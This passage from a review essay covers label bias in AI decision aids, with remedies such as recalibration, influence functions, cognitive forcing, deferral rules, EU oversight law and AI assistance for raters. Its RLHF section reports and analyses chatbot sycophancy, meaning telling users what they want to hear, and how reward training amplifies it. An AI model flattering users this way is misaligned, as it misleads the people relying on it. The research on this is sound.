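If no better label is available, a developer can sometimes improve an aid by giving it less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with models that predict arrests as a substitute for crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, a model that uses it will raise its risk estimate for that person when it should lower it.

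Their main theorem gives the effect of adding an input, such as the neighbourhood, to a model that predicts the biased label perfectly from the information it has. Take people who are alike in every other input. Let *V* be the average variance that the new input adds to the model's predictions for them, and let *C* be the average covariance between those predictions and the truth. The new input changes the model's expected squared error, measured against the truth, by

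*V* − 2*C*

With correct labels, *C* equals *V*, so the new input reduces the error by *V*. With biased labels, the input reduces the error only if *C* is more than half of *V*. If *C* is zero or negative, as in the policing example, the input always increases the error, however much it improves predictions of the label.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models on a synthetic version of the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted costs from all the available data, while the other left out demographic details and past costs. The second model identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every programme size, and it selected more Black patients.

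*C* depends on the truth, which the developer does not know, so they must either make an assumption about it or collect correct labels for a small group of cases. A group too small to train a model can still be large enough to show which inputs to leave out.

### Estimating how often the labels are wrong

A developer who knows the labellers' error rates can correct the model's probabilities directly. Let *e*₀ and *e*₁ again be their false-alarm and miss rates. If *s* is the share of positive labels that the model has learned for a certain kind of X-ray, rearranging the earlier formula gives the true probability of illness:

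*p* = (*s* − *e*₀) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

In the earlier example, experts miss 30% of patients with fluid but raise no false alarms, so dividing the model's output of 0.42 by 0.7 gives the true probability of 0.6.

The labels alone cannot supply the error rates. Suppose 100 X-rays look alike and 42 of them have the label "present". If the experts raise no false alarms, all of these situations are possible:

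| Patients who have fluid | Share of them that the experts miss | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | None | 42 |
| 60 | 30% | 42 |
| 84 | Half | 42 |

No analysis of the labels can distinguish these situations, because the labels are the same in each. More labels from the same experts would not help either.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a proof of concept, measures meant to detect biases in a dataset without outside information. The table implies that any such measure of label bias has to rest on an assumption, for example that two groups of patients are equally ill. In the paper's experiments, having too few training examples from a disadvantaged group led to less discrimination than researchers usually suppose, while biased labels could do much more damage. Collecting more examples from a neglected group may therefore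 achieve little if its labels are biased.

One way to measure the error rates is to assume that they are the same for every patient and that some X-rays are unmistakable. For a patient who is certainly ill, the model's output is 1 − *e*₁, so a highest output of 0.7 would mean that the experts miss 30% of ill patients. But this method fails if the experts miss only small pockets of fluid. They label large pockets correctly, so the model's highest output is close to 1, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the experts miss nobody.

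A safer method is to obtain trusted answers for some patients, for instance from a more sensitive scan. Suppose such scans find fluid in 100 patients, and the experts had missed it in 30 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is then about 21% to 39%. This puts the corrected probability for X-rays with an output of 0.42 between 0.53 and 0.69, so even this small sample is enough to show that these patients are more likely than not to have fluid.

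The hospital would have to choose the patients for these scans at random, because using only scans that doctors had ordered on suspicion of fluid would leave out many of the patients whom the experts had missed. It would also need enough scans to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of patients, since these rates can differ widely, as they did in Guerdan and colleagues' reanalysis.

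The formula cannot correct some errors. If experts miss every small pocket and raise no false alarms, it divides zero by zero, and the developer has to replace those labels.

### Recalibrating what a group of people report

People tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Since it affects most people in the same way, a majority vote may not correct it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed laboratory experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells, called blasts, among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts. The majority opinion of seven students missed even more, because a majority vote increases the error rate when the average voter is wrong more than half the time.

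The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged two kinds of images mixed together. Two thirds were images that needed labels, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding. The researchers varied two features of the task:

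- Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the images with known answers.
- Participants either answered yes or no, or gave the probability that the image showed a blast.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. Balanced feedback reduced the misses but increased the false alarms, although the images to be labelled had not changed.

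Participants who gave probabilities made a further correction possible. If *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one, the researchers used

log[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β

They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. A higher β raises every probability, while α controls how far the probabilities spread out. With an α of 1 and a β of 1.4, for example, a stated probability of 35% becomes 69%, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

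The researchers applied this correction to each participant's answers separately, then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and applied the correction again to the averages. The results below are from the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

| Labels | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Average of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Average of nine probabilities, each corrected for the individual | About 55% |
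| The same averages, corrected again | About 9% |

Correcting individuals' estimates made the misses worse, while correcting the group's averages removed most of them and kept false alarms at about 3%. Before the group correction, roughly three quarters of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. One likely reason is that averaging ignores the extra evidence that agreement provides. One person who notices faint signs of a rare cell is right to give it a low probability, but nine people who all notice them provide much stronger evidence.

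Epping and colleagues also trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images whose correct answers were known. The networks' misses mostly followed the same pattern as the misses in their labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% in their labels, so they did not inherit the whole bias. In the groups with 20% blasts in their feedback, the networks trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. But every kind of network gave less reliable probabilities than its training labels, so a developer would also have to recalibrate the network.

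This method needs images with trustworthy answers, which here came from three specialists in blood diseases. If the specialists share a mistake, the correction will preserve it. The images should also contain the same proportion of rare cases as the work that needs correcting, or β will be wrong. A platform that gives balanced feedback therefore needs a separate set of images for measurement, as Epping and colleagues recommend.

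Recalibration also leaves the images in the same order, from least to most likely to be a blast. It works when people notice a rare cell but are too reluctant to report it. If everyone thinks a certain kind of blast is as unlikely to be cancerous as a healthy cell, no values of α and β can separate the two.

### Searching for suspect labels

Another approach is to find individual labels that are probably wrong and ask someone to check them. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, start with a test case that the model gets wrong and look for the training examples that contributed most to the mistake. An influence function estimates how the penalty on test case *k* would change if training example *j* counted slightly more in training:

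influence of *j* on *k* = −*g*ₖᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ⱼ

Here *g*ⱼ and *g*ₖ are lists of numbers that describe how the penalty on each example changes when the model's adjustable numbers change. *H* describes how the slope of the average training penalty changes, and is used to calculate how much one example changes the model. A positive score means the training example makes the mistake worse. The researchers average each training example's scores over all the test cases the model got wrong, and treat examples with high averages as suspect.

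The method's first test used images of handwritten fours and nines, with the labels of a random 20% of the nines changed to "four". With a suitable threshold, the method found almost 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. Someone checking its suggestions would look at about 1,100 of the nearly 12,000 images, and about 96% of the images they checked would have the wrong label.

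The method worked much less well on X-rays from CheXpert, where the researchers had changed 20% of the "present" labels for fluid around the lungs to "absent". Wrong labels tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels did too. In one example, only three of the ten most suspect X-rays had a changed label. The model had 11 million adjustable numbers, so the full *H* would have had about 120 trillion entries. The researchers calculated it only for the model's last layer, and Jørgensen and colleagues think this restriction may be one reason for the weaker result.

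Both tests changed labels at random within one class, and such errors are probably easier to find than inherited ones. A nine labelled "four" conflicts with thousands of similar nines that are labelled correctly. But if experts have missed every small pocket of fluid, their labels for small pockets all agree, so none stands out.

The search also depends on correct labels for the test cases. If these labels contain the experts' mistakes, a model that misses a small pocket appears right, so the developer doesn't look for the cause. If the model detects a small pocket, it appears wrong, and the method could flag correct training labels as harmful. Influence functions can help a developer trace a known error to its source, but they cannot reveal an error that nobody has found in the test data.

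### Training the aid on what people miss

The remedies so far are meant to make the aid more accurate overall. A developer could instead try to make it accurate in the cases where people go wrong, as both papers on information overlap recommend. In the earlier example, an aid with five cues made a radiologist slightly less accurate than the 84.1% they scored alone, because they already had four of the cues. If all five were new to the radiologist, the same model puts their accuracy with the aid at 86.8%, although the aid alone would be no more accurate.

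A developer could build such an aid with two models, one that predicts the patient's condition and one that predicts the radiologist's conclusion. The aid would flag X-rays for which the first model gives a high probability of illness and the second predicts that the radiologist will miss it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart attacks has the main components of this approach, since they modelled both the test results and the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

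Another correction is to penalize the aid more during training for errors on cases that people get wrong, but this distorts its probabilities. Suppose 10 of 100 similar patients have fluid and radiologists miss all 10. If those 10 count five times as much as the others in training, the aid will output 50/140, or 36%, instead of the correct 10%. The aid could still use this number to decide which X-rays deserve another look, but should not display it as the patient's risk.

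An aid that focuses on the cases people get wrong may be more useful than one that is more accurate overall. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90 of 100 X-rays. One aid is right on exactly the same 90, so it cannot improve the radiologist's score. Another is right on only 85, including 8 of the 10 that the radiologist gets wrong. The radiologist and the second aid disagree on 21 X-rays, and the aid is right on 8 of them and the radiologist on 13. If the radiologist accepts 6 of the aid's 8 correct suggestions and rejects 11 of its 13 wrong ones, the radiologist's score rises to 94.

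But a radiologist who followed the second aid in every disagreement would score only 85. They would also see it make 13 mistakes on X-rays they had read correctly, which could make them as reluctant to follow it as the participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study were to follow the opposite aids.

This remedy also requires more data than the others, because the developer needs both the correct answer and a person's unaided judgement for each case. If the "correct" answers come from radiologists who also miss small pockets, the data will contain no record of those misses, and the aid will not learn to look for the pockets.

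## Designing the aid so that people keep judging for themselves

A developer who can't remove an aid's inherited errors can still change how people receive its advice. The developer can ask for the person's answer before showing the advice, or show the advice with an explanation or the aid's level of confidence. The developer can also assign some cases to the aid and others to the person. Each choice affects accuracy both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, and improving one often worsens the other.

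### Asking for the person's answer first

Cognitive forcing methods make it harder to accept advice quickly and push people to think about the case. Doctors already use similar methods, such as checklists and a pause before making a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing methods with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and missed it in the rest.

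Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others used a forcing method:

- Participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The last column is a calculation from the other two and the AI's accuracy.

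| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Suggestion with a forcing method | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

The three forcing methods reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, and all worked about equally well. But participants who used them were still much less accurate on meals with wrong suggestions than people without the AI. Forcing made no real difference to overall accuracy, apparently because participants also rejected more of the AI's right suggestions.

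On these figures, forcing lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 19 when the AI is wrong. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than 5/24, or about 21%, of cases. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, people would do better overall without forcing, but some kinds of patient could still benefit from it. For example, if the aid always misses small pockets of fluid, its advice is wrong for every patient who has one.

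Participants rated the designs with forcing as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though the differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, thinks professionals in medicine and law may accept such friction, but that people doing routine tasks usually abandon systems that add it.

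Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. The share rose from 3% to 6% among people low in it, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about 20 points at choosing the right ingredient, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking is weak. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait when they judged loan applications with an AI.

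Later results on forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one experiment 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

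*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing forcing methods because they explain only the machine's recommendation. A radiologist who has to pause before seeing why the aid found no fluid still gets no help looking for fluid. The paper proposes building support around the hypotheses people consider when making a decision.

Asking people to answer first may also become less effective the longer they use an aid. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment always answered before they saw the network's answer, yet their first answers drifted towards its bias.

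### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation should help people spot faulty reasoning, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could get the best score just by following it. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw the words or argument that supported the recommendation.

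Showing people the AI's confidence was enough to make the two together more accurate than either alone on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions). On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and the two together scored 89%. Adding explanations did not reliably improve on this. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

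The likely reason is that each explanation supported the AI's answer. If the AI highlights a sentence of praise, a review looks positive even if the reviewer goes on to complain. Poorly written explanations do not account for the result, since one of the researchers adapted those for the logic questions from a test-preparation book. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's uncertain advice less often, but they were not reliably more accurate, because someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

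Explanations can work better when they make the AI's mistakes easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some versions, the screen also highlighted the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

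The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where following a line takes much less work than solving the maze. The same route written as a list of directions did not help. When the researchers used blue for the part of the route beyond the wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice and that people check advice when the benefit is worth the effort.

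The maze explanations were easier to check than many other explanations are. Even someone who could not solve the maze can see a line crossing a wall. But deciding whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows fluid takes much the same skill as reading the X-ray, so a radiologist who shares the aid's blind spot is likely to find its explanation convincing.

Showing the aid's confidence has a similar weakness. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which seeing a model's confidence helped people decide how far to trust it, and another in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. But an aid that has learned to overlook small pockets of fluid will display high confidence that there are none, which will reassure the radiologist when they most need to look again.

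### Payment, feedback and training

Paying people for accuracy can make them check more. In one of the maze studies, 114 people relied less on wrong advice when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no clear effect, possibly because only the most accurate tenth of annotators could win it.

Feedback has helped less than expected. Bansal and colleagues' participants earned money for accuracy and learned after each question whether they had been right, yet explanations still misled them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied online fact-checkers who saw the correct answer after each of 30 or 40 statements. They became faster with practice but hardly more accurate. Feedback combined with payment worked better in Shaw and Nave's experiment, perhaps because their chatbot was wrong so often.

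There is less evidence on training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not report a trial of this. The closest evidence comes from Vicente and Matute, whose short warning roughly halved the errors that people continued to make without the aid. In the interview with Krass, Moehring suggests teaching people to combine probabilities better, though he calls this hard. Training on practice cases is also limited to the errors that trainers recognise.

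### Sending each case to the person or the model

Another option is to stop asking people to weigh the AI's advice. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an early summary of the Stanford radiology experiment, which concludes that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI can be corrected, the best design gives most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

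Deferral is a rule for dividing the cases. A developer can build one in three steps:

1. Collect past cases with the correct answer, the model's answer and a person's unaided answer.
2. Use them to estimate, for a new case *x*, the probability *m*(*x*) that the model would be right and the probability *h*(*x*) that the person would be right.
3. Send the case to the model if *m*(*x*) is larger than *h*(*x*), and otherwise to the person.

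It isn't safe to skip the first two steps and simply send each case to whichever party is more confident, even when both parties' probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that each is right on 80% of the cases where it is 80% sure. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining such probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

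A hypothetical set of 65 X-rays shows how this can happen.

| X-rays | Radiologist | Model | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% sure and right | 80% sure and right | Right |
| 10 | 80% sure and wrong | 67% sure and right | Wrong |
| 10 | 67% sure and right | 80% sure and wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | 67% sure and wrong | 67% sure and wrong | Wrong |

The radiologist and the model are both well calibrated, and each is right on 50 of the X-rays, but following whichever is more confident gives only 40 right answers. To avoid this, the developer needs records that show which of them tends to be right when they disagree.

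Label bias also distorts those records. Suppose a hospital has 10 X-rays with small pockets of fluid, all wrongly labelled "absent", and uses the labels to estimate who is more likely to be right.

| Who reads the X-rays | Correct by the patients' true condition | Correct by the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aid trained on these labels | 0 | 10 |
| Specialist who notices most small pockets | 9 | 1 |
| Aid trained on later scans | 8 | 2 |
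| Radiologist who overlooks most small pockets | 1 | 9 |

If the hospital pairs the first decision aid with the specialist, the rule will send X-rays like these to the aid, and the specialist, who would have found the fluid, will never see them. If it pairs the aid trained on later scans with the radiologist who overlooks small pockets, the rule will send them to the radiologist. In both cases the rule selects whichever one repeats the labels' mistake, while a rule based on the patients' true condition would make the opposite choice. Replacing a biased aid with a better one would therefore do little for these patients if the hospital kept using the old labels to decide who reads which X-rays.

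### Choosing what to show and what to automate

Ordinary deferral rules assume that people are equally accurate whatever the AI tells them and whichever cases they receive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method that allows for people's responses to the advice. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that probability. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision when

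*V*(*x*) < max{*x*, 1 − *x*}

and otherwise leave it to a person.

The shape of *V* determines how much to tell that person. Suppose some statements have a probability of 0.4 and just as many have 0.6. The designer could show the exact figures or describe them all as 0.5. Exact figures are better if the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) is higher than *V*(0.5). If *V* is convex, blurring the figures like this never helps, so the designer should always show the exact probability. Blurring might help if a confident AI made people stop looking for evidence of their own.

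The researchers first estimated *V* from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and saw probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could not search. When the AI was completely undecided, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were less accurate than the AI alone. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. But this drop in effort was too small to justify blurring the probabilities, and *V* was approximately convex.

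The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and show people the exact probability for the rest. The researchers tested this policy and four alternatives on new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show probabilities for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, give no AI advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
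| People decide everything with exact probabilities | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three coarse probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so people added something, but almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the work. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the others made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

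The method's key assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the advice is worded or on the mix of cases behind that probability. The mix usually does matter when the person and the AI have overlapping evidence. In an extreme example from the paper, they have exactly the same evidence. If that evidence is evenly balanced in every case the AI reports as 0.5, the person is right half the time. But if the AI reports 0.5 for a mixture of cases that the evidence shows are true and cases it shows are false, the person is always right.

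The assumption held fairly well for fact-checking, where the correlation between people's and the AI's assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Even there, people without AI advice did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. The assessments of a radiologist and an aid that read the same X-ray are likely to be far more correlated, so a hospital would have to test the predictions again before relying on them.

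The method also depends on its reference standard, which the designer uses both to calibrate the AI and to measure *V*. When the researchers checked 50 of their statements, they disagreed with three labels and could not settle another three. That amount of error may matter little if it follows no pattern. But if a hospital's labels omit every small pocket of fluid, the rule will automate these cases because the aid is confident and its answers match the labels, so no radiologist will have a chance to notice the fluid.

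### Errors that the person would make anyway

These designs all work only if the person has information that the aid lacks. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the designs can reduce the harm from misusing the aid's advice, but they can't add to the information that the person and the aid have between them. Deferral can select the better of two answers, but that doesn't help when both are wrong.

Forcing methods can catch some errors that the aid shares, because they can make people look harder. A radiologist who overlooked some fluid in a hurry might find it during a 30-second wait, even if the aid missed it too. But if the radiologist has learned to read small pockets of fluid as normal, they will give the same wrong answer before and after seeing the advice, so no forcing method can expose the error.

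### What EU law asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include credit-scoring tools and many medical aids. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard it when necessary, and remain alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision. They recommend deliberate points of friction, rotating staff so that attention does not lapse, and practice that maintains people's own skills.

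Staying alert to an aid's mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Most participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment noticed the mistakes, but the aid's advice still misled them.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight needs several layers. Someone can correct individual outputs as they appear, while others monitor results over days or weeks and decide whether to retrain the system or change how people use it. This longer-term monitoring is better suited to catching inherited errors. A hospital that compares many past readings with what later happened to the patients may find a pattern that no radiologist could see in a single case.

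The Act also addresses feedback loops. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after they reach the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could harm people, especially where outputs affect later inputs. This fits an aid whose advice shapes the decisions that become its next training labels. However, developers who check those labels only against similar judgements could complete the examination without finding any bias.

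None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices. The developer of an X-ray aid will therefore probably have until August 2028 to comply.

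## AI assistance for the people who rate AI systems

People who rate answers to help train chatbots typically see two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. As models write longer programs and take on work that requires expert knowledge, raters are less often able to tell which answer is better. One proposed remedy is to give them a second AI that checks facts or points out flaws.

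This second AI may repeat the raters' mistakes because it also learned from human ratings. It may also share mistakes with the model it helps to judge, because developers train most models on similar data and in similar ways. In either case, the second AI may not dispute a wrong answer, so the rater can give it a high rating without any warning.

### From a rater's mistake to a rewarded behaviour

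Raters can unintentionally reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found in existing ratings that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a preference gets into a model. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* that predicts raters' choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer *A* to answer *B* is

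1 / (1 + e^(−[*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)]))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree with it or correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward model will score that answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the strength of that penalty is β, ideal training multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β). A chatbot that originally agreed 30% of the time would agree 39% of the time with a β of 1, 76% with a β of 0.2 and 96% with a β of 0.1. A modest preference among raters can therefore become almost constant agreement in the chatbot, another case of bias amplification.

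A model can become more sycophantic even if raters do not prefer flattery in every case. Shapira and colleagues show that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreement with the user and reward across the original model's answers. To a first approximation, it rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. In their computational experiments, such differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

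They also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on the reward for agreement. In the example, subtracting 0.41 from the agreeing answer's score would keep the chatbot at 30%, but it would not remove the sycophancy the chatbot started with. The developer also has to know about the bias and be able to recognise answers that agree with the user. Many other rating errors have no recognisable sign like this.

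In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list several other distortions documented by psychologists that can affect ratings. For instance, an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. The researchers point out that few studies have applied these findings to judgements of open-ended text.

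### The problem of systematic human error

Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that training AI to do what people want requires studying people. A training method's success depends partly on human reasoning, emotion and biases, and only experiments can show how. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *link openai on why we need social scientists*, they add that this research should not wait for better AI. Safety researchers at the time often worked with simple tasks such as video games, but problems with human judgement might appear only when people discuss questions about values in ordinary language.

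The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since made "systematic human error" one of the problems in its research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* page credits Irving and Askell's early thinking for its list of sub-problems. It defines the problem through several assumptions:

- Each output of the model in training has a quality that someone could in principle establish, even if nobody can see it immediately.
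- The model knows more about the task than the raters do.
- The raters may have help from other AI systems, which are also less expert than the model.
- Developers use the raters' judgements to align the model.

The first assumption leaves out disagreements about values that facts cannot settle. Under the next two, raters are in a harder position than the radiologist with an X-ray aid, because neither the raters nor their assistants know as much as the system they are judging.

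AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's ratings or let raters discuss a case first. Pooling would not remove errors that raters share, and weighting by confidence could make those errors worse if raters feel especially sure about answers that flatter the user. AISI's other questions, such as what raters should ask the model to find out whether it is right, could lead to new evidence.

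### Fact-checking with AI assistance

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance at Google DeepMind on a task that raters already find difficult, judging whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

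The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It divided each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence. This share was a fairly good guide to how often the fact-checker was right.

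The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Without its help, 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on average. Their majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same round.

The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. On these it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore used deferral, keeping the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's verdict on the other 280. The gain from such a rule is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

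(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

This brought accuracy to 89.3% but did not correct the AI's confident mistakes. By these figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were outside the 280 that people decided. Even perfect raters could not have raised accuracy above 93.5% with this rule.

The researchers then tested whether people would do better on the difficult sentences with the AI's help. They divided new participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed the groups different parts of the AI's output. The table gives results for the 280 sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the others.

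| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the group that saw the quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdicts was reliably more accurate overall than people working alone. Adding both helped people most when the AI was right but misled them most when it was wrong. People also over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score. A verdict by itself seemed to do some harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

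Quotations probably worked better because they gave people new evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Similarly, a radiologist in the overlap model gains more from seeing the aid's one new cue than from seeing a total that combines it with four familiar cues.

Another group saw the AI argue both that the sentence was accurate and that it was not. They did not over-rely on the AI, but it did not help them either, and their accuracy was 64.9%. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and the two arguments together were twice as long as any other form of assistance. In a separate experiment, offering to double people's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time did not reduce over-reliance.

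The researchers reran the quotations version with more people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining these verdicts with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

Some of that improvement probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people without assistance were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. The quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced people's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Deferral still helped, giving 90.3% accuracy without any assistance. Developers who test assistance on new raters may therefore need to retest it once those raters have experience.

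The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so deferral may look slightly better than it would on new sentences. The reference standard also came from people, so it may contain mistakes that the participants share.

### Assistance that spreads the model's mistakes

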